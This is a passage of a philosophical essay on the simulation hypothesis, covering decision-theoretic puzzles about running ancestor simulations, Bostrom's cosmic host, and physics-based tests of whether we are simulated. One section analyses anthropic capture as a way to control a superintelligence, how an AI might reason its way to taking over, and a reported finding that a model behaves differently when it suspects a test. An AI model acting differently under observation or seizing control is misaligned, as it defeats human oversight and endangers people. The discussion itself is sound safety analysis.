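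Fusco (2023), defending causal theory against a different objection, calls this feature decision dependence and cites work on it from as early as 1978. The classic example is Death in Damascus. Death will come tomorrow for a man who can be in either Damascus or Aleppo, and Death is extremely good at predicting where people will go. If the man decides on Aleppo, he has reason to think Death will be waiting there and that he'd be safer in Damascus. If he then decides on Damascus, he has the same reason to prefer Aleppo.

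In 2007, the philosopher Andy Egan described a closer parallel, the Psychopath Button, which kills all psychopaths when pressed. You would like to live in a world without psychopaths, but not enough to die for it, and you are fairly sure you aren't one. But you also believe that only a psychopath would press the button. Before you decide, you think pressing it probably won't kill you, so causal theory seems to recommend pressing it. Once you have decided to press it, you should expect to die, because your decision is evidence that you are a psychopath.

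Greene notes that Margaret can be in the same position. Her credence that running the program would kill her may be below one half, even though it would be above one half if she knew she was going to run it. Egan thinks such cases are counterexamples to causal theory, because the theory uses the lower credence. On Frank Arntzenius and James Joyce's view, Margaret should take account of what she learns from her own deliberation, so her credence keeps shifting and causal theory recommends neither running the program nor refraining. Greene doubts this, partly because of an example from Arif Ahmed. Suppose the man in Death in Damascus could use a randomizing device that saves half of the people who use it. On Arntzenius and Joyce's view, he still should not use it.

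Other philosophers think causal theory survives Egan's cases. Ahmed (2010), in *Smokers and psychos*, argues that they add nothing to the objection from Newcomb's problem. There, a reliable predictor has put a million dollars in a closed box only if it predicted that you would leave behind the thousand dollars next to it. Causal theory tells you to take both the box and the thousand, since the million is already there or it isn't, and people who do so usually end up with only the thousand. Ahmed argues that someone who can accept that result should be able to accept the results in Egan's cases. Bales (2020) argues that Egan's objection fails on one view of what a decision theory evaluates, combined with a popular account of intentions. *Causal Decision Theory is Safe from Psychopaths* (2019) also defends causal theory.

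### Why the dispute matters little for Margaret

Thomas proves a result about self-location that shows how far Margaret's credence can fall. If you would expect N simulated people like you for each unsimulated one, assuming that you aren't simulated, then the odds that you are simulated are at least N to 1.

In his example, if you aren't simulated, there is a 90% chance that there are no simulated people like you and a 10% chance that there are a hundred for every unsimulated person, so the expected number is ten. If being unsimulated in a world with simulations has a relative probability of 1, then being unsimulated in a world without them has a relative probability of 9, and being simulated has one of 100. The odds that you are simulated are therefore 100 to 9 + 1, or ten to one, even though most unsimulated civilizations never run simulations.

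Now suppose Margaret thinks that, if she is the original, she has a one-in-a-thousand chance of running the program. Since the program creates a million copies, she should expect a thousand simulated Margarets for each original, and the odds that she is simulated are at least a thousand to one. For $t$ to fall below one half, her chance of running the program as the original has to be below one in a million. If termination is a thousand times as bad as the results are good, that chance has to be below one in a billion.

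So running the program looks attractive to Margaret only if she is almost certain that she won't run it. Philosophers can disagree about whether causal decision theory lets her settle on not running it, but even if she wavers forever, she will almost certainly never run it.

Instability isn't a good reason to ignore the danger either. Saad makes a similar point about evidence for the simulation hypothesis, which some people dismiss because it seems to undermine itself. A mountain climber short of oxygen may conclude that her brain isn't working properly. That conclusion casts doubt on the reasoning that led to it, but she would be foolish to dismiss it.

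### Two conclusions that come apart

Greene concludes from the case that Margaret has a strong reason not to run the program, and therefore little reason to write it. If she expects to refrain for reasons that the original would share, she can also conclude that she isn't simulated, even before the program is finished. By this reasoning, we shouldn't run ancestor simulations, and if civilizations like ours would refrain for the same reasons, we probably aren't in one.

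The second lesson depends much more on other people's choices. Margaret's simulator is Margaret herself, but ours might mind termination less than we do or reason badly. Greene also considers a future in which running ancestor simulations is so easy that individuals can decide for themselves whether to do it. If any of these possibilities is likely, we can infer little from our own restraint about whether someone is simulating us.

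As he points out, this gives us no additional reason to run simulations. It strengthens the case for refraining, because a civilization that expects to refrain can no longer infer that it is at the basement level and therefore safe. But it also removes most of the support for his reassurance that we are unsimulated. Both effects are stronger the more reckless we think other civilizations are.

Greene defends the reassurance by comparing ancestor simulations to nuclear weapons and vicious nanobots. If individuals can always get hold of such things, advanced civilizations will destroy themselves, which is the first of Bostrom's alternatives. If advanced civilizations survive, they must have learned to keep people from using dangerous technologies, which would include ancestor simulations.

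The comparison fails at the basement level, where ancestor simulations don't carry this danger. A civilization that lets people release nanobots dies out, so carelessness about nanobots reduces the number of careless civilizations. A basement-level civilization that lets people run ancestor simulations survives and may create billions of simulated civilizations, which increases the number of simulated people.

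Saad doubts that restraint would be widespread without strong central control, or coordination with almost universal compliance, because simulations would eventually be cheap enough for small groups to run. He considers all large simulations with conscious minds, not just ancestor simulations. If they become feasible, he thinks there is about a 25% chance that nobody will run them on a large scale. That includes about a 5% chance that humans will universally enforce a ban and about a 15% chance that we will lose control to artificial agents that choose not to run them. These are guesses, but someone who shares them can't be confident that nearly all civilizations would refrain.

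### What it would mean to reach the switch

Greene also relies on Bostrom's claim that if we were about to switch on our own ancestor simulations, we would have very strong evidence that we are simulated. Thomas rejects the common view behind this claim, that finding that many simulations are being run, or running them ourselves, must raise the odds that we are in one.

The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of his paper describes a case in which you stumble upon a lab running billions of simulations. If you know only that the lab appears to be running them, it is unclear whether you are more or less likely to be simulated. But most simulations probably don't contain simulations of their own, so if the lab really is running them, that could be evidence that you aren't in one.

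Thomas's earlier figures show how large the effect could be. The odds were ten to one that you are simulated, and an unsimulated civilization had a 10% chance of running simulations. Suppose that only one simulated world in a thousand contains simulations of its own. Discovering that your world contains simulations is then a hundred times as probable if you aren't simulated as if you are. That discovery would change the odds from ten to one in favour of your being simulated to ten to one against.

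The same happens in Margaret's case, but too late to help her decide whether to run the program. When she is about to run it, she is almost certainly a copy, and she has only this fact to go on. If she runs it and is still there to read the results, she is the original.

Our case differs because every simulated Margaret reaches the decision, whereas most simulated civilizations might not. Suppose there are a million simulated civilizations for every unsimulated one that becomes able to run ancestor simulations, but only one in ten million simulated civilizations gets that far, because their simulators end them earlier or are interested in other periods. Then civilizations about to run ancestor simulations would include one simulated civilization for every ten unsimulated ones, and a civilization in that position would have about a 9% chance of being simulated.

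Bostrom's claim therefore depends on how many simulated histories last long enough to include the invention of ancestor simulations. Greene's advice depends less on this. If simulators always terminate civilizations that run ancestor simulations, someone who thinks termination is a thousand times as bad as the results are good should refrain from running them when her chance of being simulated exceeds about 0.1%. A 9% chance is about ninety times that threshold, so she should refrain even though she probably isn't simulated.

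### How certain we would have to be

Unlike Margaret, we don't know that running an ancestor simulation from inside another one causes termination. Greene answers that termination would also be far worse for us, relative to the benefits, than it is in her case. He appeals to his premise that an experiment is rational only if it is exceedingly unlikely to destroy us, and gives the Large Hadron Collider as an example. Under the formula for causal theory, refusing an experiment with a 0.001% chance of disaster means treating the disaster as about 100,000 times as bad as success is good, which gives a sense of how strict his standard is.

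A less strict standard is still demanding. Suppose we are about to run our first ancestor simulation and think there is a 50% chance that we are simulated ourselves. If termination would be a thousand times as bad as the results would be good, we should refrain unless the chance that simulators would respond by terminating us is below 0.2%. Simulators would have alternatives to termination, such as capping our computing power, but someone could think they would very probably use one without being 99.8% sure of it.

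Physicists had better evidence that the collider was safe. Cosmic rays, some with more energy than the collider can produce, have been striking the Earth and other bodies for billions of years, and the Earth is still here. The equivalent evidence in our case would be a universe full of advanced civilizations. As Saad points out, if anything such civilizations do, including running simulations, could trigger a shutdown, one of them would probably have triggered it before we came along. We see no such civilizations, so we don't have that evidence.

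Simulators may permit a few levels of nesting. Greene thinks the risk would remain too large to ignore unless they permitted a great many, and notes that we couldn't find out how many they permit. The risk is greater than he suggests if each civilization runs many simulations. Torres thinks we are probably far from the basement level, and by the same reasoning almost every civilization would then be at the deepest level permitted, where running another simulation is fatal. Permitting thirty levels instead of three would reduce the risk much only if each civilization ran very few simulations. If each ran one and simulators permitted nine levels, one civilization in ten would be at the deepest.

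The possibility of an afterlife raises the threshold only slightly. If there were a 50% chance that terminated people went on to lives as good as the ones they had lost, termination would be 500 times as bad as success is good, rather than 1,000 times, and the threshold would rise from 0.1% to 0.2%. A 90% chance would raise it to about 1%. A much better afterlife could reverse the conclusion, but Greene sees no strong reason to expect one.

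Saad also considers whether termination might be an escape from something worse, if our world's future would otherwise contain more suffering than any good could make up for. Even then, he warns, causing termination too soon could be a grave error. He compares it to jumping overboard from a slowly leaking ship. Jumping may be your best plan, but it is worth waiting to see whether someone fixes the leak or finds a lifeboat.

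### What we would gain, and who would pay for it

All these thresholds depend on how valuable ancestor simulations would be. Greene thinks they could be enormously valuable for historical and social research. Saad adds that they could help us study catastrophes and how to prevent them. A civilization that expected to learn from simulations how to avoid extinction might reasonably accept some risk of termination.

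But researchers could get part of this benefit without creating conscious minds. Saad expects that most large social simulations will contain none, and some purposes don't require them. For example, a model of a nuclear winter could help people prepare for one even if nobody inside the model experiences it. Greene's calculation should therefore include only the benefit of what conscious simulations would teach us beyond what simpler ones could. The smaller this added benefit is, the lower the risk of termination we should accept.

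Simulated people might also suffer. A faithful simulation of the fourteenth century would include the Black Death, and running a million of them would multiply that suffering a million times. Greene mentions a proposal to use simulations to study criminal sentencing, and asks readers to imagine an advanced version containing simulated jails. Saad lists such research among the ways simulations could themselves be catastrophes. This suffering seems a better reason for restraint than the risk of termination, because it matters just as much if we are not in a simulation. The argument depends on simulated people being able to suffer, but so does Greene's worry that we might be simulated ourselves.

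### Running simulations as good news about ourselves

Evidential theory can also give us a reason to run simulations. Saad describes "salvation simulations", whose inhabitants are safe from catastrophes but have misleading evidence that they are in danger. If civilizations like ours ran enough of these, we would probably be in one, and therefore safe. Setting up a fund to pay for them once they become feasible would be evidence that civilizations like ours do run them. That is a reason to set up the fund under evidential theory, but not under causal theory, because the fund can't change what kind of world we already live in.

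By the same reasoning, some research simulations are a bad idea. Saad warns against studying catastrophes by simulating people like us who face them, since this would raise the probability that we are in such a simulation. For example, if we ran a million simulations of a nuclear arms race to count how many ended in war, we would have to take seriously the possibility that our own arms race was being simulated for a similar study.

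He thinks that even people who favour causal theory should give these arguments some weight, since they shouldn't be certain that causal theory is right. In a survey he cites, 39.0% of philosophers gave the answer usually associated with causal theory in Newcomb's problem, and 31.2% gave the evidential one. Suppose you have only 10% credence in evidential theory. The fund costs 1, and under evidential theory the good news is worth 100 because it concerns so many copies. Weighting the net value under each theory by your credence in it gives 0.1 × 99 − 0.9 × 1 = 9, so setting up the fund is the better choice.

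A small credence leads to this large conclusion because evidential theory counts far more as being at stake. Saad acknowledges that other ways of handling the uncertainty would limit the influence of a theory with such high stakes, or ignore theories you think are probably wrong. He admits that his conclusion is "weird and wacky" but defends it.

Saad also concludes that salvation simulations can do very little about catastrophes that arrive before we can run them, as one caused by a badly designed superintelligence might. We will run the simulations only if we survive until then, and by then the danger will have passed. This conclusion may be too hasty. If we committed ourselves now to running them later, our commitment would be evidence that other civilizations had made the same one, and some of those may have survived and be simulating us. But this relies on a correlation with civilizations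 we know nothing about, which is much weaker than Margaret's correlation with her own copies.

One of Saad's other suggestions would solve Margaret's problem. He imagines simulations whose inhabitants have a "totem", an easy way to tell that they are simulated. Margaret could add a message to her program that appears whenever a simulated Margaret is about to run it and tells her that she is simulated. The simulated Margarets would read the message, decide not to run the program, and live out their lives. A Margaret who saw no message would know that she was the original and could run the program safely. Expecting to run it would no longer be evidence that she was about to die, so the instability would disappear. She would lose almost nothing by adding the message, because without it the program would have ended those simulations at the same moment.

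A civilization could adopt the same rule and warn the people in its ancestor simulations before they started simulations of their own. If it never received such a warning, it could rule out simulators who follow the rule, but not those who would terminate it without warning.

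## Whether a superintelligence, or those who build one, should take simulators into account

A superintelligence would face the same uncertainty as Margaret, and it might have better reasons than she does to think it lives in a simulation. Bostrom thinks people should mostly act as they would anyway, but he makes an exception for superintelligence, partly because the hypothesis might change what a superintelligence chooses to do.

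Whether simulators will intervene in our world is a separate question from whether an AI will believe they might, and from whether its builders should plan for this. An AI could believe in simulators who don't exist and behave differently as a result, which would give its builders something to plan for even though nobody would ever intervene.

### Why an AI might find the hypothesis more probable

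People who doubt that software can have experiences can answer the simulation argument by saying that they have experiences, so they probably aren't software. An AI can't use this answer, because it already knows that it is software. It may also know that many systems like it have run in artificial environments that developers built to train and test them.

Bostrom gave another reason in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. A newly built superintelligence uses only a small part of one planet's resources, so a mature civilization could simulate it with far less computing power than it would need for one that had spread across galaxies. Even if few civilizations ran such simulations, simulated superintelligences at that early stage could greatly outnumber unsimulated ones.

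The objections to the simulation argument still apply to a superintelligence. An AI inside a simulation would have no better evidence than we do about the computers outside it, and it might reject Bostrom's indifference principle, as Weatherson does. A superintelligence may give the hypothesis a high probability, but we can't assume that it will, because nobody knows how it would judge these disputes.

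### Anthropic capture

Bostrom's name for one possible result is anthropic capture. An entry on the EA Forum defines it as a method of control in which an AI thinks it might be in a simulation and tries to behave in ways its simulators will reward. *Superintelligence 13*, a reading group's summary of part of the book, lists it alongside more familiar methods such as restricting an AI's contact with the world or shutting it down if it crosses some boundary. Anthropic capture is unusual because the simulators don't have to exist. The argument goes roughly like this:

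1. The AI thinks there is a substantial chance that it lives in a simulation.
2. What happens in simulations matters enough to its goals to affect its choices.
3. It thinks simulators are more likely to reward it for cooperating with its makers than for rebelling.
4. Therefore, it cooperates, even if it could take over the world and would in fact gain by doing so.

Whether premise 2 holds depends on how much the AI wants. As an example with invented numbers, suppose an AI wants a small stock of reward tokens, and getting all of them is worth 1 to it. If the AI is not in a simulation, taking over is worth 1 and cooperating is worth 0.95, because its makers might not keep their promises. If it is in a simulation, some simulators give it everything if it cooperates and nothing if it takes over, others do the reverse, and the rest treat both choices the same.

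If this AI thinks there is a 50% chance that it is in a simulation, it should cooperate as long as the share of simulators who reward cooperation exceeds the share who reward takeover by more than 5 percentage points. If it thinks the chance is 10%, the gap has to be more than 45 points, and at 1% no gap is large enough.

An AI that wants as many paperclips as possible is much harder to influence in this way. It could probably make far more of them at the basement level than in a simulation, so the Napoleon argument applies to it. Bostrom therefore expects it to act much as if it were certain it wasn't simulated. The exception would be an AI that expected its simulators to reward it with resources outside the simulation, where there might be room for far more paperclips.

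### What an AI would expect simulators to reward

Premise 3 is harder to defend. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares criticize it in *What if we make it think it's in a simulation?*, a web page that accompanies their 2025 book about superintelligence, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They mainly criticize a plan they have heard from AI researchers, in which developers would train an AI in a small simulation, release it into a larger one, and repeat this until it could never be sure that it had reached the real world.

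Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence to be able to tell the real world from a simulation built by its developers. The real world contains far more computing power than the AI needs to run, as well as a plausible history of how the AI came to exist. It also reacts in ways that are hard to fake. If a superintelligence made a clever trade on the stock market, a billion human trades might follow within a day, and its developers couldn't convincingly invent all of them.

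This is a good objection to relying on simulations that humans build, but more advanced simulators might be able to fake all of it. Yudkowsky and Soares grant that a superintelligence might worry a little about such simulators, but they argue that it would have no particular reason to think the simulators cared how it treated humans. The resources humans control would certainly be useful to it at the start, whereas punishment by the simulators is speculative. The simulators might even be upset, for some unknown reason, if it *didn't* kill the humans.

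These possibilities cancel out only if the AI finds them about equally likely, and there is some reason to think it wouldn't. Developers who test an AI in a virtual world usually want it to cooperate with them, and it is harder to think of simulators who would reward it for killing its makers. Turchin and colleagues' benevolent AI, which runs simulations to deter hostile AIs from harming humans, would also favour cooperation.

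But a simulator studying how superintelligences behave might not reward anything. Turchin and colleagues also describe abandoned simulations, which keep running after their creators have lost interest, leaving nobody to please. They think that superintelligent AIs are the most probable simulators at present, but that we may be unable to guess what kind. Their candidates range from a young AI to an evil one.

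In the example with reward tokens, a gap of slightly more than 5 points is enough to make an AI cooperate. This makes anthropic capture more plausible than it first sounds, but also fragile. If the AI thinks the gap is 6 points and then hears an argument that lowers its estimate to 4, it has a reason to take over. A superintelligence would probably think of many such arguments. It might also decide that its simulators want to be entertained, as Hanson suggested about ours, and its attempts to entertain them could be very dangerous.

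### Models that suspect a test

AI models that suspect they are being tested offer some evidence about the link between belief and behaviour. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, found that OpenAI's GPT-5 "sometimes reasons about the fact that it is being tested" and changes its approach to suit the kind of test. *If Anyone Builds It* quotes this finding from the report that OpenAI published with GPT-5 in 2025.

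The finding shows that a model's beliefs about its situation can affect what it does, which anthropic capture requires. But it is weak evidence about how a superintelligence would act if it suspected it lived in a simulation. GPT-5 learned from a great deal of human writing, so it has some basis for guessing what human testers want, and no AI has comparable information about simulators. A test also happens within a world that the model takes to be real, whereas the simulation hypothesis concerns everything the AI has observed. Finally, the finding shows only that models behave differently when they suspect a test, not that they behave better.

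A model's ability to recognize tests may count against relying on anthropic capture. A model that can often tell when it is being tested may also become confident at other times that it isn't. If it cooperated only because it thought it might be in a test, it would then have no reason to continue.

### The cosmic host

Builders might have a reason to consider simulators even if no AI would do so by itself. Bostrom (2024), in *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host*, argues that we should build any superintelligence to respect the wishes of any beings that already exist elsewhere. The paper is a draft in outline form, and he hedges most of its claims.

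The cosmic host is the being or group of beings whose preferences and agreements prevail at the scale of everything that exists. It could include simulators, civilizations that span galaxies, superintelligences or gods. Bostrom thinks one probably exists because it could come about in several independent ways. If we live in a simulation, at least one simulator exists. If the universe is infinite or extremely large, it probably contains very advanced civilizations. Some theories in physics imply many other universes, and many religions include a god.

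*God the Cosmic Host and AI Creation* (2024), written by a religious transhumanist, argues that it is incoherent to trust that humanity has a superhuman future while doubting that superhuman intelligence already exists. That is too strong, since a person could consistently think that we are among the first, or that the others are too far away to matter. The argument has more force against someone who expects our descendants to run vast numbers of ancestor simulations, because by the simulation argument we are then probably in one.

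Cosmic norms are rules that members of the host share, much as countries share the Geneva Conventions. Bostrom suggests that these norms could arise if civilizations develop similar values as they mature, negotiate rules when they meet, or cooperate at a distance by predicting one another's choices. He acknowledges that the host's members might instead be in conflict, though even enemies can agree on who should settle their disputes.

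The host could also influence places it can't reach. Suppose we care about the people in a distant galaxy, and the civilization that rules them treats them better if it predicts that beings like us will follow the norms. We then have a reason to follow the norms, even though no signal ever passes between us and that civilization.

### Reasons to respect cosmic norms

The prudential argument is that what happens to us, or to things we care about, may depend on whether we follow the norms. If we live in a simulation, our simulators could reward or punish us directly. If we are not in a simulation, a more advanced civilization might still reach us, or a superintelligence that we build might join the host.

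Bostrom also offers three moral arguments. The first is that morality might consist partly in cosmic norms, or an idealized version of them. The second relies on ordinary duties to others. If everyone else in a train's sleeping compartment wants the window open, you may have a moral reason to leave it open even if you are strong enough to close it. The third is that the host's members know far more than we do about nearly everything else, so they may know more about morality too.

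From these arguments, Bostrom concludes that we should try to make any superintelligence a good cosmic citizen, much as parents try to raise good citizens. It would cooperate and contribute to the good of others, though the norms might allow it to use some of its resources for its own purposes. He also thinks we shouldn't decide for ourselves how much influence it deserves. The host might give every civilization one vote or distribute votes by energy use, and we shouldn't insist on whichever scheme seems fairest to us.

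The fullest reply is *What can we say about the cosmic host*, a 2026 LessWrong post. It distinguishes norms, which last because many parties expect each other to comply, from domination, in which a stronger party imposes a rule and loses almost nothing by doing so. The post sets simulations aside, but the distinction matters greatly for them. Simulators have almost complete power over the people inside, who never agreed to enter and can't leave. The comparison with fellow passengers on a train therefore fits distant civilizations much better than simulators. We might have a strong prudential reason to obey simulators but hardly any moral reason.

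Bostrom notes that some prudential reasons depend on uncertainty and might disappear for a later civilization that knew more about its situation. Similarly, an AI that respects simulators only because it might be simulated would lose that reason if it became convinced that it wasn't.

### Whether to build superintelligence, and how fast

Bostrom thinks the host may want us to build superintelligence. We are too weak to affect much beyond our own planet, and we know little about cosmic norms. A superintelligence could work out those norms and might be able to apply them across a large region that the host can't reach. If it were fully aligned with the host, the risk to the host would also be limited, because it would shut itself down if it concluded that the host didn't want it to exist.

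This argument works best for a host that can't reach us, but simulators presumably can. They could add a superintelligence to our world without waiting for us to build one. Bostrom replies that they might have reasons not to interfere. He imagines parents who hope that their child will take over the family farm, but who wouldn't use a serum that guaranteed this choice. Simulators could hope that we freely choose to build superintelligence. But they could equally hope that we freely choose not to, so we can't infer from their restraint which choice they would prefer.

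Distant civilizations might not want another superintelligence either. *What can we say about the cosmic host* describes several kinds of civilization that don't fit Bostrom's picture. Some might value the diversity of other civilizations and avoid influencing them. Others might sleep for billions of years until the universe is cold enough for more efficient computing, and want only to stop anyone from taking their resources in the meantime. Such a civilization might well prefer that we never build a superintelligence that could spread through space.

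Delaying superintelligence seems relatively unimportant to Bostrom as a matter of time, because a century is negligible on an astronomical scale, though he notes that about 60 million people die each year. Simulators might also care how much computing the simulation needs. Delay reduces that amount if they run the simulation until a fixed date, but increases it if they run it until superintelligence arrives.

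Delay might also change what kind of superintelligence we build, but Bostrom finds it very unclear whether the host would like the result more or less. He concludes that, other things being equal, the host probably disfavours delays that greatly raise the chance that we never build one.

He compares two six-month pauses. In one, a developer that is a year ahead of its rivals stops to check its safety measures. The rivals would eventually catch up, which limits how long this pause can last. In the other, world leaders impose a global ban on running advanced AI. He thinks the ban would do more to raise the chance that we never build superintelligence, since public support for it and the power of the agencies enforcing it could both grow during the six months. If a delay doesn't raise that chance, he thinks the host may prefer that we solve alignment, the problem of giving an AI the goals we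 intend, before building superintelligence.

Bostrom's argument therefore supports speed only weakly, and only if the host wants a superintelligence here. It bears more on design. He thinks a host would probably care more about how cooperative a new AI was than about its exact goals, and that modest goals would make cooperation easier. Humans are fairly modest in this sense, because we would much rather have one galaxy for certain than a 1% chance of a hundred.

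The host's preferences might conflict with human interests, however. Bostrom considers the possibility that failures of alignment nearly always produce AIs with the same goal. If most members of the host came from such failures, they might prefer that our attempt at alignment fail too. A builder who put the host's wishes first would then have a reason to do something disastrous for humans.

### How anyone could learn the norms

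*What can we say about the cosmic host* divides Bostrom's reasoning about cosmic norms into five steps, each of which depends on the ones before it. Advanced civilizations must be rational in some recognizable way, coordinate on a huge scale, and have stable preferences about the cosmos. Some of those preferences must give us moral or prudential reasons to act, and a superintelligence must be able to discover them. If each step had a 70% chance of being true given the earlier ones, the chance that all five were true would be about 17%.

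The last step is especially doubtful. A superintelligence might not be able to establish that the host exists by reasoning alone, and might need evidence such as a signal from space. It could predict how distant civilizations think only if they made decisions in similar ways, and minds that evolved in very different conditions might not. The difficulty is worse for simulators, since they control all the evidence that we or an AI could gather.

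Bostrom accepts that without communication, we may be able to learn about the cosmic host's moral views only through our own moral thinking. He recommends imagining how our choices would look to observers with different origins, and keeping resources available until we know more. Both recommendations are sensible, but a careful person who had never heard of the cosmic host might follow them too.

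The LessWrong post also suggests five possible norms: keeping beliefs accurate, giving weight to the interests of everyone who can be helped or harmed, putting the prevention of extreme suffering first, cooperating with others to the extent that decisions are linked, and avoiding irreversible mistakes. The principles are attractive, but the post proposes them for agents who are already reflective and cooperative, and paperclip maximizers would have little reason to put suffering first.

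A more cautious suggestion in the same post is to give cosmic norms a small weight in an AI's decisions and increase it as evidence about them accumulates. If the weight began at 1%, the norms would usually decide only between options that were otherwise nearly equal.

The post also reports early experiments on whether current models would defer to a host. Its author used AI models to draft two sets of principles, one assuming a 10% chance that the host exists and the other a 90% chance, and tested models on 30 moral scenarios. Google's Gemini 3 Pro more often chose answers that favoured the host when given the 90% version. Anthropic's Opus 4.5 stayed strongly pro-human, and OpenAI's GPT-5.1 generally put reducing suffering first.

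A follow-up, *ECL pilled models write constitutions for ASI*, found that Gemini was still easy to steer after the author removed everything about aliens and simulations and left only principles of decision theory, so belief in simulators doesn't seem to explain the change in its answers. Most of these results come from only three runs, and answering a question about a story is very different from deciding whether to take over the world.

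### What builders could plan for

Developers could plan for an AI's beliefs about simulators by choosing those beliefs themselves. *A testable framework for AI alignment* (2026) proposes giving AIs a worldview called Simulation Theology, in which a power outside the universe runs our world for the sake of its human inhabitants. In this worldview, the AI can never outgrow that power, however capable it becomes. Harming humanity would threaten the simulation on which the AI depends, and replacing humanity would gain the AI nothing, because the simulation exists to collect human lives.

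The proposal makes humanity the purpose of the simulation for the stated reason that this helps alignment, and it avoids claims that current knowledge rules out. Both make it less dishonest than tricking an AI with a fake world, but neither gives the AI any evidence that the worldview is true. A superintelligence that understood why its builders had chosen the belief would have a good reason to doubt it, and might begin to do so just as it became powerful enough to need restraining.

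Builders can plan without deciding what simulators want. They can try to find out whether an AI thinks it might be in a simulation, what it expects simulators to reward, and how its behaviour would change if it became certain that it was or wasn't in one. If it treats people well only while it is unsure, that is a serious flaw, whether or not simulators exist.

Builders can also try to give the AI modest goals and make it care about people directly. An AI with modest goals is the kind that anthropic capture could restrain, and a cosmic host would probably find it easiest to live with. It would also have less to gain from taking over the world, even if it were certain that nobody was simulating it.

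## Whether we could find out, and whether trying is dangerous

An AI trying to learn whether it lived in a simulation would have to find out from the inside, as we would. Physicists have proposed experiments to test this, known as simulation probes, and a few physicists claim to have shown that nobody could be simulating us.

An observation could confirm the simulation hypothesis, refute it, or only make it more or less probable. A message from the simulators might confirm it, but a thousand years without one wouldn't refute it. A discovery about how often civilizations destroy themselves could change how probable the hypothesis is without confirming or refuting it.

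### A grid in the cosmic rays

Physicists who study the strong nuclear force already simulate very small universes. They replace continuous space and time with a grid of points and compute the fields at each point. These universes are a few femtometres across, and a proton is between one and two femtometres wide.

In *Constraints on the Universe as a Numerical Simulation* (2012), Beane, Davoudi and Savage asked what we would see if someone had simulated our universe in the same way. They assumed a cubic grid and the method that takes the least computation, without the corrections that physicists now often add.

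A grid limits how much energy a particle can have, and the limit is lower if the points are further apart. The most energetic particles we observe are cosmic rays. Their numbers drop at roughly $10^{20}$ electronvolts, which physicists can explain without a grid, because protons above a certain energy collide with the faint radiation left over from the Big Bang and slow down. If the points of a grid were more than about $10^{-12}$ femtometres apart, the cosmic rays would stop at a lower energy than they do. The spacing of any such grid must therefore be at most about a trillionth of the width of a proton.

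If the grid were cubic and just coarse enough to cause the drop itself, the directions of the most energetic cosmic rays would have the symmetry of a cube. Directions on a cubic grid aren't all alike, because the next point along the diagonal of a cube is about 1.7 times as far away as the next point along an edge. *The Search for Technosignatures* (2026), a review of possible signs of advanced technology, still gives a cutoff that varies across the sky as the sign to look for. If the grid is much finer, the collisions with radiation stop the protons first and hide the grid's effect.

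Beane and colleagues also considered the muon, a heavier relative of the electron, whose measured magnetism differed slightly from the theoretical value. Attributing the whole difference to a grid gave a limit on the grid's spacing thousands of times weaker than the one from cosmic rays. Many other new theories could explain the difference, so a cubic pattern in the sky would be much more direct evidence of a grid. Even then, they note, something other than a grid could make some directions special, and space might also be grainy without anyone having made it that way.

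Greene thinks an abnormal result could prove that we live in a simulation. He argues that the abnormality would be either a real feature of a simulated world or an illusion created by the program, and that we would be simulated in both cases. But he leaves out a third possibility, that it is a real feature of an unsimulated world whose physics we had misunderstood. Physicists who find something odd usually have good reason to try that explanation first.

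Finding no pattern would be only weak evidence against the simulation hypothesis. Beane and colleagues concede that corrections are so easy to add that probably only the very earliest simulations would lack them. If your credence in the hypothesis is one third, and you think 1% of simulations would use a grid coarse enough to detect, a perfect search that found nothing should lower your credence from 33.3% to 33.1%. Bostrom doubts that simulators would use a uniform grid, since it would waste an enormous amount of computing on places nobody is looking at.

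### Claims that a simulation is impossible

In 2017, some news outlets reported that physicists had ruled out the simulation hypothesis. The research concerned quantum Monte Carlo, a family of methods for estimating the properties of quantum systems by random sampling. The methods work well if all the contributions to the estimate are positive. If many are negative, the positive and negative contributions nearly cancel, and random errors swamp the small remainder. Physicists can sometimes rewrite a problem to remove the negative contributions. In *Quantized gravitational responses, the sign problem, and quantum complexity*, Ringel and Kovrizhin (2017) showed that a particular physical property prevents the usual kind of rewriting in certain systems, some of them related to the quantum Hall effect.

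This result concerns one family of algorithms running on classical computers, and Bostrom replies that simulators could use quantum computers. Greene's broader reply is that to show we aren't simulated, a physicist would have to show that no computer could produce the pattern of our *observations*. It isn't enough to show that computers have difficulty simulating a quantum system that we believe underlies those observations.

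The astrophysicist Franco Vazza (2025) made a more direct attempt in *Astrophysical constraints on the simulation hypothesis for this Universe*, using the link between information and energy to estimate the energy and power a simulation would need. He considered simulating the entire visible universe, the Earth alone, and a low-resolution Earth with just enough detail to agree with observations of high-energy neutrinos. In every case, the energy or power needed was either incompatible with known physics or astronomically large. He concluded that a universe with the same properties as ours could never simulate ours, though one with very different physics might.

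That exception is large, because we can't check the physics outside a simulation from within it. Edge and Brown (2026) published a commentary on the paper in the same journal. Simulism's *Physicists Keep Refuting the Wrong Simulation Hypothesis*, an article about their commentary, calls the paper technically impressive but objects that it doesn't address Bostrom's basic premise.

Bostrom says that critics like Vazza wrongly assume a fully comprehensive simulation. This isn't quite fair, since one of Vazza's cases is a low-resolution Earth. But Bostrom's simulators could get by with even less detail. They wouldn't need to keep a whole planet at any fixed resolution, because they could make up a neutrino reading when somebody was about to look at the detector. Vazza's calculation counts heavily against the scenario where our descendants compute our whole world in detail under the same physics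 as ours, but it mostly doesn't apply to the kind of simulation Bostrom describes.

### The argument from undecidability

Faizal, Krauss and colleagues (2025), in *Consequences of Undecidability in Physics on the Theory of Everything*, claim that no universe of any kind could simulate ours. Their argument goes roughly like this:

1. A theory of everything that a computer could run would be a formal system, with a finite list of axioms and mechanical rules for deriving consequences from them.
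2. Gödel proved that any consistent system of this kind that can express arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. Related theorems by Tarski and Chaitin add further limits.
3. Some of these unprovable truths are physical facts, such as the exact microscopic state of a black hole.
4. A complete theory therefore needs something beyond computation that settles which statements are true. They call it a truth predicate, and suggest that it exists in nature as much as the geometry of spacetime does.
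5. A simulation is a computation, so it would leave this out.
6. Therefore, our universe is not a simulation.

Redden (2025), in *Provability vs. Execution*, a short comment by an independent author, identifies the weak point by distinguishing what a system can prove from what a computer can run. His example is Conway's Game of Life, in which each square of a grid is alive or dead and a few simple rules determine its next state from its neighbours. No general method can tell you whether an arbitrary starting pattern will ever settle down. But a computer doesn't need the answer to run the game, because it only has to apply the rules to each grid to get the next one.

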